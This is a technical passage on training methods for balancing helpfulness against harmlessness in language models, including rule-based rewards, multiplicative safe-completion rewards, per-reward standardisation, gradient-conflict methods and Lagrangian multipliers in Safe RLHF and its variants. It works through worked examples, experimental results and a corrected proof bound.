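OpenAI kept the sum but stopped choosing the weights by hand. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and add a score for following written rules. A language model reads each response and estimates the probability that simple statements about it are true, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. The total is

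$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

where each φ is one of about 20 such features and each w is its weight.

To find the weights, the team generated four responses to each prompt with a known order of quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The fit then minimises a hinge loss over pairs of responses:

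$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. In the serial-killer example, the helpfulness score is 4 points higher for the instructions, so the rule score has to be at least 5 points higher for the refusal. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop and adjusts them to the scale of the helpfulness scores. For harmless requests, the rules rank refusals below helpful answers, which directly discourages over-refusal.

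Researchers on the team then judged responses from three large models without knowing which model had written them.

| Training signal | Responses without unsafe content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64 | 98.13 |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100.00 | 84.70 |
| Helpfulness and rule score | 97.27 | 97.01 |

Training with rules gave the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but not the safest model. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 passed 95.19% of responses from the model trained with rules and 98.76% from the one trained with human safety data.

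The human-data model's comparison data may also have caused some of its over-refusal. In an early run, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set because the data contained too few refusals ranked low. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, but such gaps are easier to avoid when a program generates the responses.

When Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts, leaving only the rule score, over-refusal rose slightly. This is relevant to Llama 2's gate because it suggests that helpfulness is worth scoring even on prompts where safety comes first.

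### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI introduced a different rule with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with GPT-5's predecessor, o3, which had learned to decide whether to refuse mainly from the apparent intent of the request. The older model gave full details when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

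The new training judges the response instead. One scorer rates its helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response with a severe violation has an s of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Borderline violations get intermediate values. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative. The invented scores below show how the rule works on a risky request.

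| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview without usable detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

Without the credit for indirect help, a bare refusal would have an h near 0 and earn almost the same reward as dangerous instructions, so the policy would have little reason to prefer refusing. Even with the product, greater helpfulness can partly make up for lower safety. A response with an h of 1 and an s of 0.6 earns more than a perfectly safe one with an h of 0.5, so the safety scorer has to give low scores to anything OpenAI wants to rule out.

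Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on examples of full answers, partial answers without operational detail, and refusals with alternatives. Under its revised policy on illicit behaviour, the test is whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model can describe common car-theft methods in general terms.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the new training made responses to dual-use requests safer and kept safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a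 bare refusal the lowest mark and credits the alternatives that the new training encouraged.

Outside reviewers provided more independent evidence by judging responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, and its failures were less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, these two models differ in much more than safety training.

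The controlled experiment compares two whole training methods, which differ in both their example responses and their rewards. It is good evidence for training models to give partial answers, but it cannot show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A weight in a sum has its intended effect only if the two scores vary by similar amounts. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, notes that a reward with high variance can dominate the total even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

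GRPO does not solve this on its own. It turns the scores for a group of responses into advantages, which determine how strongly to encourage or discourage each response, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and standardise the total. *GDPO*, a 2026 paper from Nvidia by Liu, Dong and colleagues, proposes standardising each reward within the group before adding. The table shows the difference for three responses when helpfulness and harmlessness (the cost with its sign reversed) each have a weight of 1.

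| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum after standardising each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The plain sum ranks the responses by harmlessness alone, because the harmlessness scores vary ten times as much as the helpfulness scores. After standardisation, A is one standard deviation above average on helpfulness and one below on harmlessness, and C is the reverse, so A and C tie when the two scores are weighted equally.

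Liu and colleagues also show that standardising the total discards information. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both tests. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 if the other response passes one test, but −1.41 and 1.41 if it passes both. GDPO then standardises the combined advantages over the whole training batch so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards.

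The team tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In a tool-use task, it raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81% and its rate of correctly formatted outputs from 76.33% to 80.66%. The method seems to help with safety too. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) found that standardising each score increased the area under the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.8481 to 0.8735 for Qwen3.5-9B.

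Standardising also has a drawback for safety. Suppose three recipes have costs of −3.2, −3.1 and −3.0. All are clearly safe, and the differences are probably noise, but standardising makes them count as much as the differences between −10, 0 and 10. The policy would then learn to prefer the lowest-cost recipe about as strongly as it learns to prefer refusing a request for bomb instructions over answering it. Setting every negative cost to zero before standardising might fix this, because the safety labels put the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero.

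Weights may not work even when the two scores have comparable scales. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in short responses, it learned to be brief within about 100 steps and initially became less accurate. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correct mathematics that reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Refusing is similarly easy to learn, so a small change in a safety weight may have no effect and a larger one may have too much.

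A gate that rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

For safety, this gate should give credit for helpfulness only when a response is safe. Nvidia advises making the easier reward depend on the harder one, so that the policy has to work on the harder one first. But for a chatbot, harmlessness is often the easier quality and also the more important one. If harmlessness earned credit only when a response was helpful, a refusal would get nothing, while harmful instructions would still get credit for being helpful.

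### When the two updates conflict

The methods so far combine scores before calculating an update, while others work on the update itself. For each quality, training can calculate a gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that improves that quality fastest. If the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness point in partly opposite directions, a step along their weighted average may improve one quality and worsen the other.

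Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, address this with RACO. It has no reward model or cost model, and applies the DPO loss separately to the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At each step, RACO:

1. Calculates the two gradients, g₁ and g₂, and their weighted average g₀, using the developer's preference weights.
2. Looks near g₀ for the direction that most improves whichever quality would do worse. This gives a correction made of a share p₁ of the first gradient and a share p₂ of the second.
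3. Reduces either share to the developer's weight for that quality if it is larger.
4. Adds the correction, rescaled to a fixed fraction c of the length of g₀.

Without the third step, clipping, the correction can override the developer's priorities. Suppose the developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, but the correction is 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness. Clipping leaves the helpfulness share at 0.3 and lowers the harmlessness share from 0.7 to 0.2, so harmlessness makes up 40% of the correction instead of 70%.

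The paper proves that if RACO converges, it reaches a point where the weighted loss is flat and no small change would improve both qualities at once. The theorem also holds when c is 0, which turns the correction off and leaves the ordinary weighted loss. The proof therefore shows that the correction preserves this guarantee, but the claim that it improves the balance depends on experiments.

Those experiments are fairly encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained four models of about 4 billion parameters on BeaverTails and compared RACO with two other methods that use weighted losses. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons, which GPT-5.1 judged mainly on harmlessness. When harmlessness had the larger weight, RACO lost some match-ups overall, winning as few as 43.37% of comparisons. The team attributes this to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more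 helpfulness, which GPT-5.1's judging would not reward. The best c also ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model, so developers have to tune it too.

Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) protects a model's existing abilities instead of balancing two preferences. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first run the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and record the inputs that each layer receives. If K is the matrix of those inputs, W the layer's weights and Δ the change that safety training makes, they want ΔK to be zero, because then

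$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer gives the same output as before on those examples. To achieve this, NSPO projects every safety gradient onto the null space of K, which means removing the part that would change those outputs. What remains still improves safety if the step is small enough, unless the projection removes everything.

The protection covers the recorded examples and inputs that are combinations of them, but not everything a user might call a general ability. It is approximate because real data rarely leave any direction completely unused, and the team treats directions with very little activity as free. Recording more examples preserved abilities better but left less room to improve safety.

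The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. The first two rows measure how often harmful requests succeeded, so lower is better.

| Test | Before training | NSPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 13.83 | 0.50 | 32.25 |
| SORRY-Bench | 41.88 | 19.54 | 37.95 |
| MATH | 74.80 | 75.05 | 44.63 |
| AlpacaEval, instruction following | 94.35 | 94.33 | 57.02 |

NSPO made the model much safer with almost no loss of ability, though Llama3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score fell from 96.15% to 93.23%. Safe RLHF made the model worse at mathematics and less safe on HarmBench, perhaps because its scoring models were trained on answers from much weaker models.

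NSPO's training reward, however, comes only from a safety classifier, Llama Guard, and does not favour a useful answer over a refusal. The projection protects ordinary mathematics and coding, but the model may represent a harmless question about poisons more like a dangerous request than like a mathematics or coding task. None of the 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal, so these results do not show whether NSPO improves the balance or mainly teaches the model to refuse more.

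The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. RACO needs a separate gradient for each quality, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that GAPO, another gradient-based method, also needs a backward pass for each one. NSPO needs only the safety gradient. Because it also drops the KL penalty, its steps on Llama3-8B-Instruct took about 85 seconds, compared with 108 for standard GRPO.

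### Which balances a weighted sum can reach

Even with comparable scales and perfect scorers, a weighted sum may be unable to find some of the best policies. Suppose a developer could train only three policies, with these average scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Permissive | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, since none is at least as good as another on both qualities. But if the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always has a weighted score of 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy. If it scored 6 on both qualities instead, it would win whenever the weight on helpfulness was between 0.4 and 0.6.

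*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains choosing weights geometrically, as sliding a straight line across the plot of achievable scores and stopping at the last point it touches. The line can touch any part of the Pareto front that bulges outward, but it misses any part that curves inward.

A weighted sum can therefore reach every point on the front if the set of achievable scores is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable points is also achievable. The set would be convex if a policy could be any probability distribution over responses, because policies could then be mixed. For example, a policy that copied the cautious policy half the time and the permissive policy the other half would score exactly 5 on both qualities. However, all the points on a straight part of the front tie for one choice of weights,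 so training could end at any of them. A real network has a limited size and uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may not be able to reproduce such a mixture, and its front can curve inward in places.

Few users would want a chatbot that refuses half of all requests at random and answers the rest without restraint. Its average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are reasonable, but it is neither useful nor safe. OpenAI avoids rewarding this behavior by multiplying the two scores for each response before averaging across responses. A harmful answer and an empty refusal both score close to zero, so alternating between them does too.

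Multiplying the policy's average scores is a different rule, and it can select a policy that lies in a dent. Under this rule, the balanced policy in the table scores 16 and the other two score 0. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument for the logarithm of such a product, but presents it as a theoretical possibility.

Training several policies with evenly spaced weights does not give evenly spaced balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. Many weights can lead to almost the same policy, while a small change elsewhere can skip a large part of the front. *SURF* (2026) presents a way to choose weights that spread the policies evenly.

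Enforcing a safety limit with a multiplier does not fully avoid the geometric problems of a weighted sum, because training still maximises a weighted sum for any given value of the multiplier. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, point out that in a convex problem the right multiplier leads to the best policy within the limit. Training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is not a convex problem, so even the best multiplier may lead to a policy that breaks the limit or is less helpful than it could be.

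## Letting the penalty on harm adjust during training

Safe RLHF replaces a fixed weight on harm with a multiplier that training adjusts until the policy's average cost meets the developer's limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the multiplier to a price for breaking that limit.

### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues originally wrote the limit for every response:

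$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

Here θ stands for the policy's weights. A language model can hardly satisfy this condition literally, because it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words, including harmful ones. For the relaxed version, which limits only the average, write J_R for the average reward and J_C for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit d:

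$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d$$

The task is now to maximise J_R while keeping J_C at or below zero. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem with no separate constraint:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The inner maximisation enforces the limit. If the policy is over the limit, J_C is positive, and a large enough λ makes the total arbitrarily bad. If the policy is under the limit, the maximum is at λ = 0, and only the reward counts. Solving the inner problem exactly would make λ jump between zero and infinity, so in practice training alternates between small updates to the policy and to λ.

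### How one update works

Each update in Safe RLHF has five steps:

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward model and the cost model each give one score to every finished response.
2. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm calculates k, the logarithm of how much more probable the policy made the token than the reference model did. It subtracts half of the KL charge from the reward and adds the other half to the cost.
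3. Two critics estimate the reward and the cost to expect. Comparing the actual scores with these estimates gives each token one advantage for reward and another for cost.
4. PPO turns the advantages into a reward loss and a cost loss, combines them using the current multiplier, and updates the policy. A supervised loss on the original instruction data helps to keep the policy from forgetting how to write ordinary answers.
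5. The algorithm compares a moving average of recent costs with the limit and changes the multiplier.

With a second scorer and a second critic, the developer has to run six models instead of the four that ordinary PPO needs.

The split in step 2 makes sense once the two scores are combined in step 4, where the algorithm also divides by 1 + λ:

$$\frac{\big(r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big) - \lambda\big(c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k$$

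Dividing by 1 + λ stops the update from growing as the multiplier λ rises. When λ is 0.5, the reward has two thirds of the weight and the cost one third. When λ is 4, the reward has one fifth and the cost four fifths. The KL penalty stays at β/2 in both cases because the reward and the cost each include a penalty of β/2. If the reward carried the whole penalty, a λ of 4 would cut it to a fifth of its size, and the policy could drift furthest when the pressure to reduce cost was greatest.

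PPO's clipping takes the smaller of two terms, which keeps a single update from moving the policy too far toward higher reward. Dai and colleagues' published loss applies the same rule to the cost. Because training should lower the cost, taking the smaller term leaves cost-reducing steps unclipped. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called PPO-Lagrangian, avoids this problem by subtracting λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage before clipping.

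The multiplier changes by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

where α is its learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. The extra λ on the right appears because this is an ordinary gradient step on ln λ, and the slope of λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C.

In the second round of training, Dai and colleagues used a starting multiplier of 0.5, a rate of 0.04 and a limit of −3. If the policy's average cost is −1, it is on the safe side of zero but exceeds the limit by 2. The multiplier's logarithm then rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, so the new multiplier is 0.5 × e^0.04, or about 0.52. In the serial-killer example, the refusal outscores the instructions once the multiplier λ passes 0.57, which would happen on the fourth such update.

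The larger the multiplier gets, the faster it grows. If the violation stayed at 2, the multiplier would take 13 updates to pass 1, seven more to pass 2 and only three more to pass 4. Normally the cost falls long before then, but if the policy cannot bring the cost within its limit, the multiplier keeps growing. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* caps the multiplier to guard against this, in a test on a model with only 70 million parameters.

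A small multiplier, by contrast, rises too slowly. If it has fallen to 0.05 during a safe period, it needs about 225 updates at a violation of 2 to get back to 0.5. The first round of Safe RLHF lasted only about 300 steps.

The team changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
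| Multiplier's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL weight β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B as their starting model partly because it gave both safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. After each round, the tuned model became both the starting point and the reference model for the next. The KL penalty therefore limited how far the policy could drift within each round, but not across all three rounds.

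The researchers collected 464 new prompts in the second round and 636 in the third by attacking the latest model. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others produced refusals that were themselves harmful. When a researcher asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then compared knives and guns.

The responses annotators judged became much safer over time. According to counts from Dai and colleagues, both responses were unsafe in 44% of pairs in the first round and 6% in the third.

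On the team's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs. The team converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The win rates in the table are calculated from these ratings using the standard Elo formula.

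| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Implied win rate | Gain in harmlessness | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 363.86 | 89% | 237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% | 268.31 | 82% |

In the third round, the policy was already safe enough, and most of the improvement was in helpfulness. An adjustable multiplier should produce this pattern, but each round also added new prompts, judgments and scorers, so the total gain cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

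The 2.45% figure also depends heavily on the prompts. When Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF policy on JailbreakBench, 43% of its answers were unsafe, including 12 of the 20 on malware and hacking. Safe RLHF made the model much safer on the kinds of requests it was trained on, but left it fairly easy to jailbreak.

### Against seven fixed weights

A more direct test of the multiplier is to replace it with a constant. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided the extreme results of the other weights, but Safe RLHF improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more.

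That result is a little surprising because, once the multiplier settles, Safe RLHF also maximises a fixed weighted sum, so some constant weight should do about as well. The best constant may have been between those the team tried. Changing the weight during training may also itself help, for example by letting the policy learn to be safe first and useful later. The comparison may also have been uneven. The formula for the fixed weights, R − vC, is not divided by 1 + v, so a weight of 100 may have made the scores so large that the KL penalty hardly mattered.

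The evidence is also limited because it comes from one small model from 2023 and the team assembled the evaluation prompts itself, taking a tenth of them from its own red-teaming. Under GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness, a response that is already safe should "bring more helpful information", so its harmlessness scores partly measure helpfulness. This would favour a balanced policy over a very cautious one.

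Using a multiplier saves labour regardless of the judge, because a developer may get a good balance from one training run instead of having to train several policies with fixed weights and choose among them. But the multiplier has its own settings, and bad ones can make training unstable.

### Lag and oscillation

The multiplier reacts to violations only after they happen. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) analysed the consequences in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, using control theory, which deals with systems such as thermostats. The usual multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control.

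When the policy's cost is over the limit, the multiplier rises and the cost begins to fall, but the multiplier keeps rising until the cost reaches the limit. The multiplier is then at its highest, so the cost keeps falling and the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The multiplier gradually comes down, the cost drifts back over the limit, and the cycle repeats. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does.

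Stooke and colleagues show that the equations for this process are those of an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. To damp it, they add two terms to the multiplier:

$$\lambda = K_I \times (\text{sum of past violations}) + K_P \times (\text{current violation}) + K_D \times (\text{recent change in the violation})$$

The constants K set the strength of each term, and λ still cannot go below zero. The proportional term, with K_P, lets λ fall as soon as the violation shrinks. The derivative term, with K_D, responds to whether the violation is growing or shrinking, but the team warns that it can itself cause instability. In one simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the ordinary method oscillated throughout training, while the version with all three terms settled and mostly stayed within the limit.

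*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a known problem even with a single multiplier, and argues that it gets worse when a neural network sets a different multiplier for each situation. One reason is that the network may spread a high penalty from a dangerous situation to safe ones nearby.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots, which train for far longer than chatbots. A language-model run of a few hundred updates may be too short for repeated cycles, but it could still end partway through one, with a policy that is over the limit or too cautious.

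### Averaged policies and the scale of the scores

Oscillation also makes the theoretical guarantees less useful. For the ordinary method, the guarantee usually covers the average of the policies produced during training, because the individual policies can circle the best solution while their average approaches it. A developer could in principle deploy that average by saving every version and choosing one at random for each response. Developers are unlikely to want to do this with a large language model, and Pandit and colleagues point out that averaging the model's weights instead is not realistic.

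Some convergence proofs also assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that training may therefore pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A faster multiplier reacts sooner but is more likely to overshoot.

The right learning rate for the multiplier λ depends on the scale of the reward scores. If a new reward model ranks responses exactly as the old one did but doubles every score, the λ needed to balance reward against cost also doubles. Because the Safe RLHF rule multiplies each update by the current λ, the percentage change in λ about doubles too, and a learning rate that used to be stable may make λ oscillate.

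Doubling every cost, along with the limit, is less of a problem. The right multiplier halves while the violation doubles, so λJ_C stays the same if the developer also halves the starting multiplier. With the simpler rule that adds αJ_C to λ, the percentage change in λ would be four times as large. The logarithmic rule is more robust to rescaling of costs than of rewards. Stooke and colleagues propose a more general remedy that makes the multiplier insensitive to the relative scale of reward and cost.

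### A fixed penalty above the limit

In CS-RLHF, Pandit and colleagues avoid these problems by not adjusting the multiplier at all. Their policy maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\, 0\big)$$

with a constant λ. If a batch's average cost is over the limit, the full penalty applies, and if it is under, there is no penalty. An ordinary multiplier works differently, because as long as it is positive, the policy still gains from reducing its cost further below the limit.

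Suppose every reward is between −R_max and R_max, and λ is at least R_max/ε. Pandit and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises this objective then earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and that its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε.

The first claim is correct. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the policy with the highest total (reward minus penalty) must have at least as much reward. To prove the second claim, the team supposes that the policy with the highest total exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its total is then below R_max − λε, which is zero or less. The team then states that the best policy within the limit has a total of at least zero, which would be a contradiction.

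That last step fails when rewards can be negative. A safe policy's average reward may be as low as −R_max, and the contradiction then requires R_max − λε to be no more than −R_max. The correct condition is

$$\lambda \ge \frac{2R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

A small example shows that the factor of two is necessary. Suppose the limit is 0, a safe response has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, and a harmful response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. For an ε of 0.8, the published condition allows a λ of 1.25. The harmful response's total is then −0.25, higher than the safe response's −1, so the policy produces the harmful response and exceeds the limit by 1, more than the 0.8 allowed. With the corrected λ of 2.5, the harmful response's total falls to −1.5, so the policy produces the safe response.

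The original bound holds if the best safe policy has an average reward of at least zero. But Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so a developer can't assume this condition is met.

The theorem also guarantees little at the settings the team used. The training code clips scores at 50 and sets λ to 20. If R_max is 50, the corrected bound allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 5, and the original bound allows 2.5. The classifier's cost is always between 0 and 1, so neither bound rules anything out. Under the corrected bound, guaranteeing an excess of no more than 0.1 would take a λ of 1,000. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that training finds the best possible policy. Any case for CS-RLHF therefore has to come from experiments.

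The most useful experiment tests each of the two cost models with each of the two ways of setting the penalty. The table shows the percentage of responses that people judged both safe and helpful.

| Cost model | Penalty | Team's own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusting multiplier | 59.2 | 47.0 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| Classifier | Adjusting multiplier | 65.6 | 64.5 |
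| Classifier | Fixed | 90.3 | 85.5 |

The fixed penalty helped with both cost models, but much more with the classifier. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, ranked the four policies in the same order on JailbreakBench, rating 53.0%, 63.5%, 68.0% and 93.5% of their answers safe. In a larger human comparison on 1,172 prompts, the full CS-RLHF method beat Safe RLHF by a smaller margin, winning 54.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59.5% on harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win.

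These are good results, but part of the gain may come from the size of the penalty. With a cost between 0 and 1, a multiplier near 1 can subtract at most about one point of reward from a harmful answer, while a fixed penalty of 20 can subtract up to 20. If the adjusting multiplier started near 1, as in Safe RLHF, and had little time to grow, the experiment compared a weak penalty with a strong one. Starting the adjusting multiplier at 20 would be a fairer test.

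The CS-RLHF settings also list puzzling thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, since a cost between 0 and 1 can never fall that low. If these values were taken literally, the penalty would never switch off, and CS-RLHF would be a weighted sum with a weight of 20. More likely, the signs follow the convention in Safe RLHF, where the formula adds the threshold to the average cost, which would make the real limits 0.4 and 0.5.

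A fixed penalty also needs tuning. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trying several values. When they let it vary between 3 and 10, about half the answers to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe. At a constant 30, all the answers were on the safe side of the threshold, but many had low rewards, including some that were safe and potentially useful. The team lists a stable way of adapting λ as future work.

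The fixed penalty acts roughly like an adjusting multiplier when the policy is near the limit, because its average weight depends on the share of batches penalised. Some batches will be over the limit and others under it, partly by chance. If the penalty of 20 applies to one batch in ten, its average weight is about 2. This needs no separate variable that can lag behind, but the policy may still oscillate around the limit because each batch gets either the full penalty or none.

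### Correcting for the next step

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) keeps the adjusting multiplier but changes the rule for updating it. A "last-iterate" guarantee covers the final policy, which is the one a developer deploys. "Primal-dual" means training the policy and the multiplier together, and "optimistic" means using a prediction of the next gradient.

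A simple example shows why ordinary updates can fail. One update changes x to increase the product xy, while the other changes y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0, but each update uses the other number's current value, so the pair spirals outward. With a step size of 0.5, six ordinary updates increase the pair's distance from the solution from 1 to 1.95.

The optimistic method replaces the latest gradient g with

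$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$$

In the same example, six of these updates bring the pair to a distance of 0.63. For a multiplier, g is essentially the violation of the limit. If the violation has just fallen from 3 to 2, the optimistic rule uses 1 instead of 2, so the multiplier rises more slowly even before the cost reaches the limit.

The second form of the expression is closely related to the controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed, although Li and colleagues apply their rule to the logarithm of the multiplier. Each update adds the latest change in the violation, and over many updates those changes add up to the current violation. The rule therefore combines an integral term with a proportional one.

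Li and colleagues prove two results. In the first, the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, and the algorithm calculates every update exactly. The final policy and multiplier then approach the best solution at a steady geometric rate, given suitable step sizes and three assumptions:

- At least one policy satisfies the safety limit with room to spare.
- All rewards and costs stay within fixed bounds.
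- The reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.

The second result covers policies with a fixed number of weights, such as neural networks. It assumes that at least one such policy satisfies the limit by some margin, that small changes in the weights cause only limited changes in the log-probabilities, and that the error in each update is small. Under these conditions, training gets close to the best solution but may not reach it.

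The size of that neighbourhood depends on the update error and the minimum probability, which is extremely small for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the least likely response of 100 tokens has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The guarantee may therefore be very loose for a real chatbot. The guarantee also applies to natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how much it changes the output distribution, but the language model experiment used PPO.

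The team first tested the method on a problem with two possible responses. The response with the higher reward was unsafe enough that the policy could choose it at most 30% of the time. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic updates settled on the solution.

The second test used Alpaca-7B, the first-round scorers from Safe RLHF and about 27,000 training prompts. The optimistic version reached the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. However, the team chose settings that would make ordinary training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's rate was 0.5, or 12 to 50 times the one in Safe RLHF. The team also applied the optimistic rule only to the multiplier and updated the policy with standard PPO.

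This is good evidence that the method tolerates aggressive settings, but it doesn't show an advantage at ordinary ones, where lowering the learning rate is simpler. The evaluation also used reward and cost models instead of people, so a policy that exploited errors in those models could have scored well. Even so, the method stores only one extra number, for the multiplier, and is easy enough to try when a run oscillates.

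### What to plot during training

Many of these failures are visible during a run. A developer should plot the average cost of each batch and its moving average, with the limit drawn as a horizontal line. The multiplier should be plotted directly below on the same time axis, preferably with a logarithmic vertical scale. Other useful curves are the average reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the share of responses with a cost above zero. The developer should also periodically measure how many requests from a fixed harmless set the policy refuses.

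| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The cost settles near the limit and the multiplier levels off | The limit is working | Check the answers with people before stopping |
| The multiplier falls towards zero and the cost stays under the limit | The limit no longer affects training | Tighten the limit if people still find too many harmful answers |
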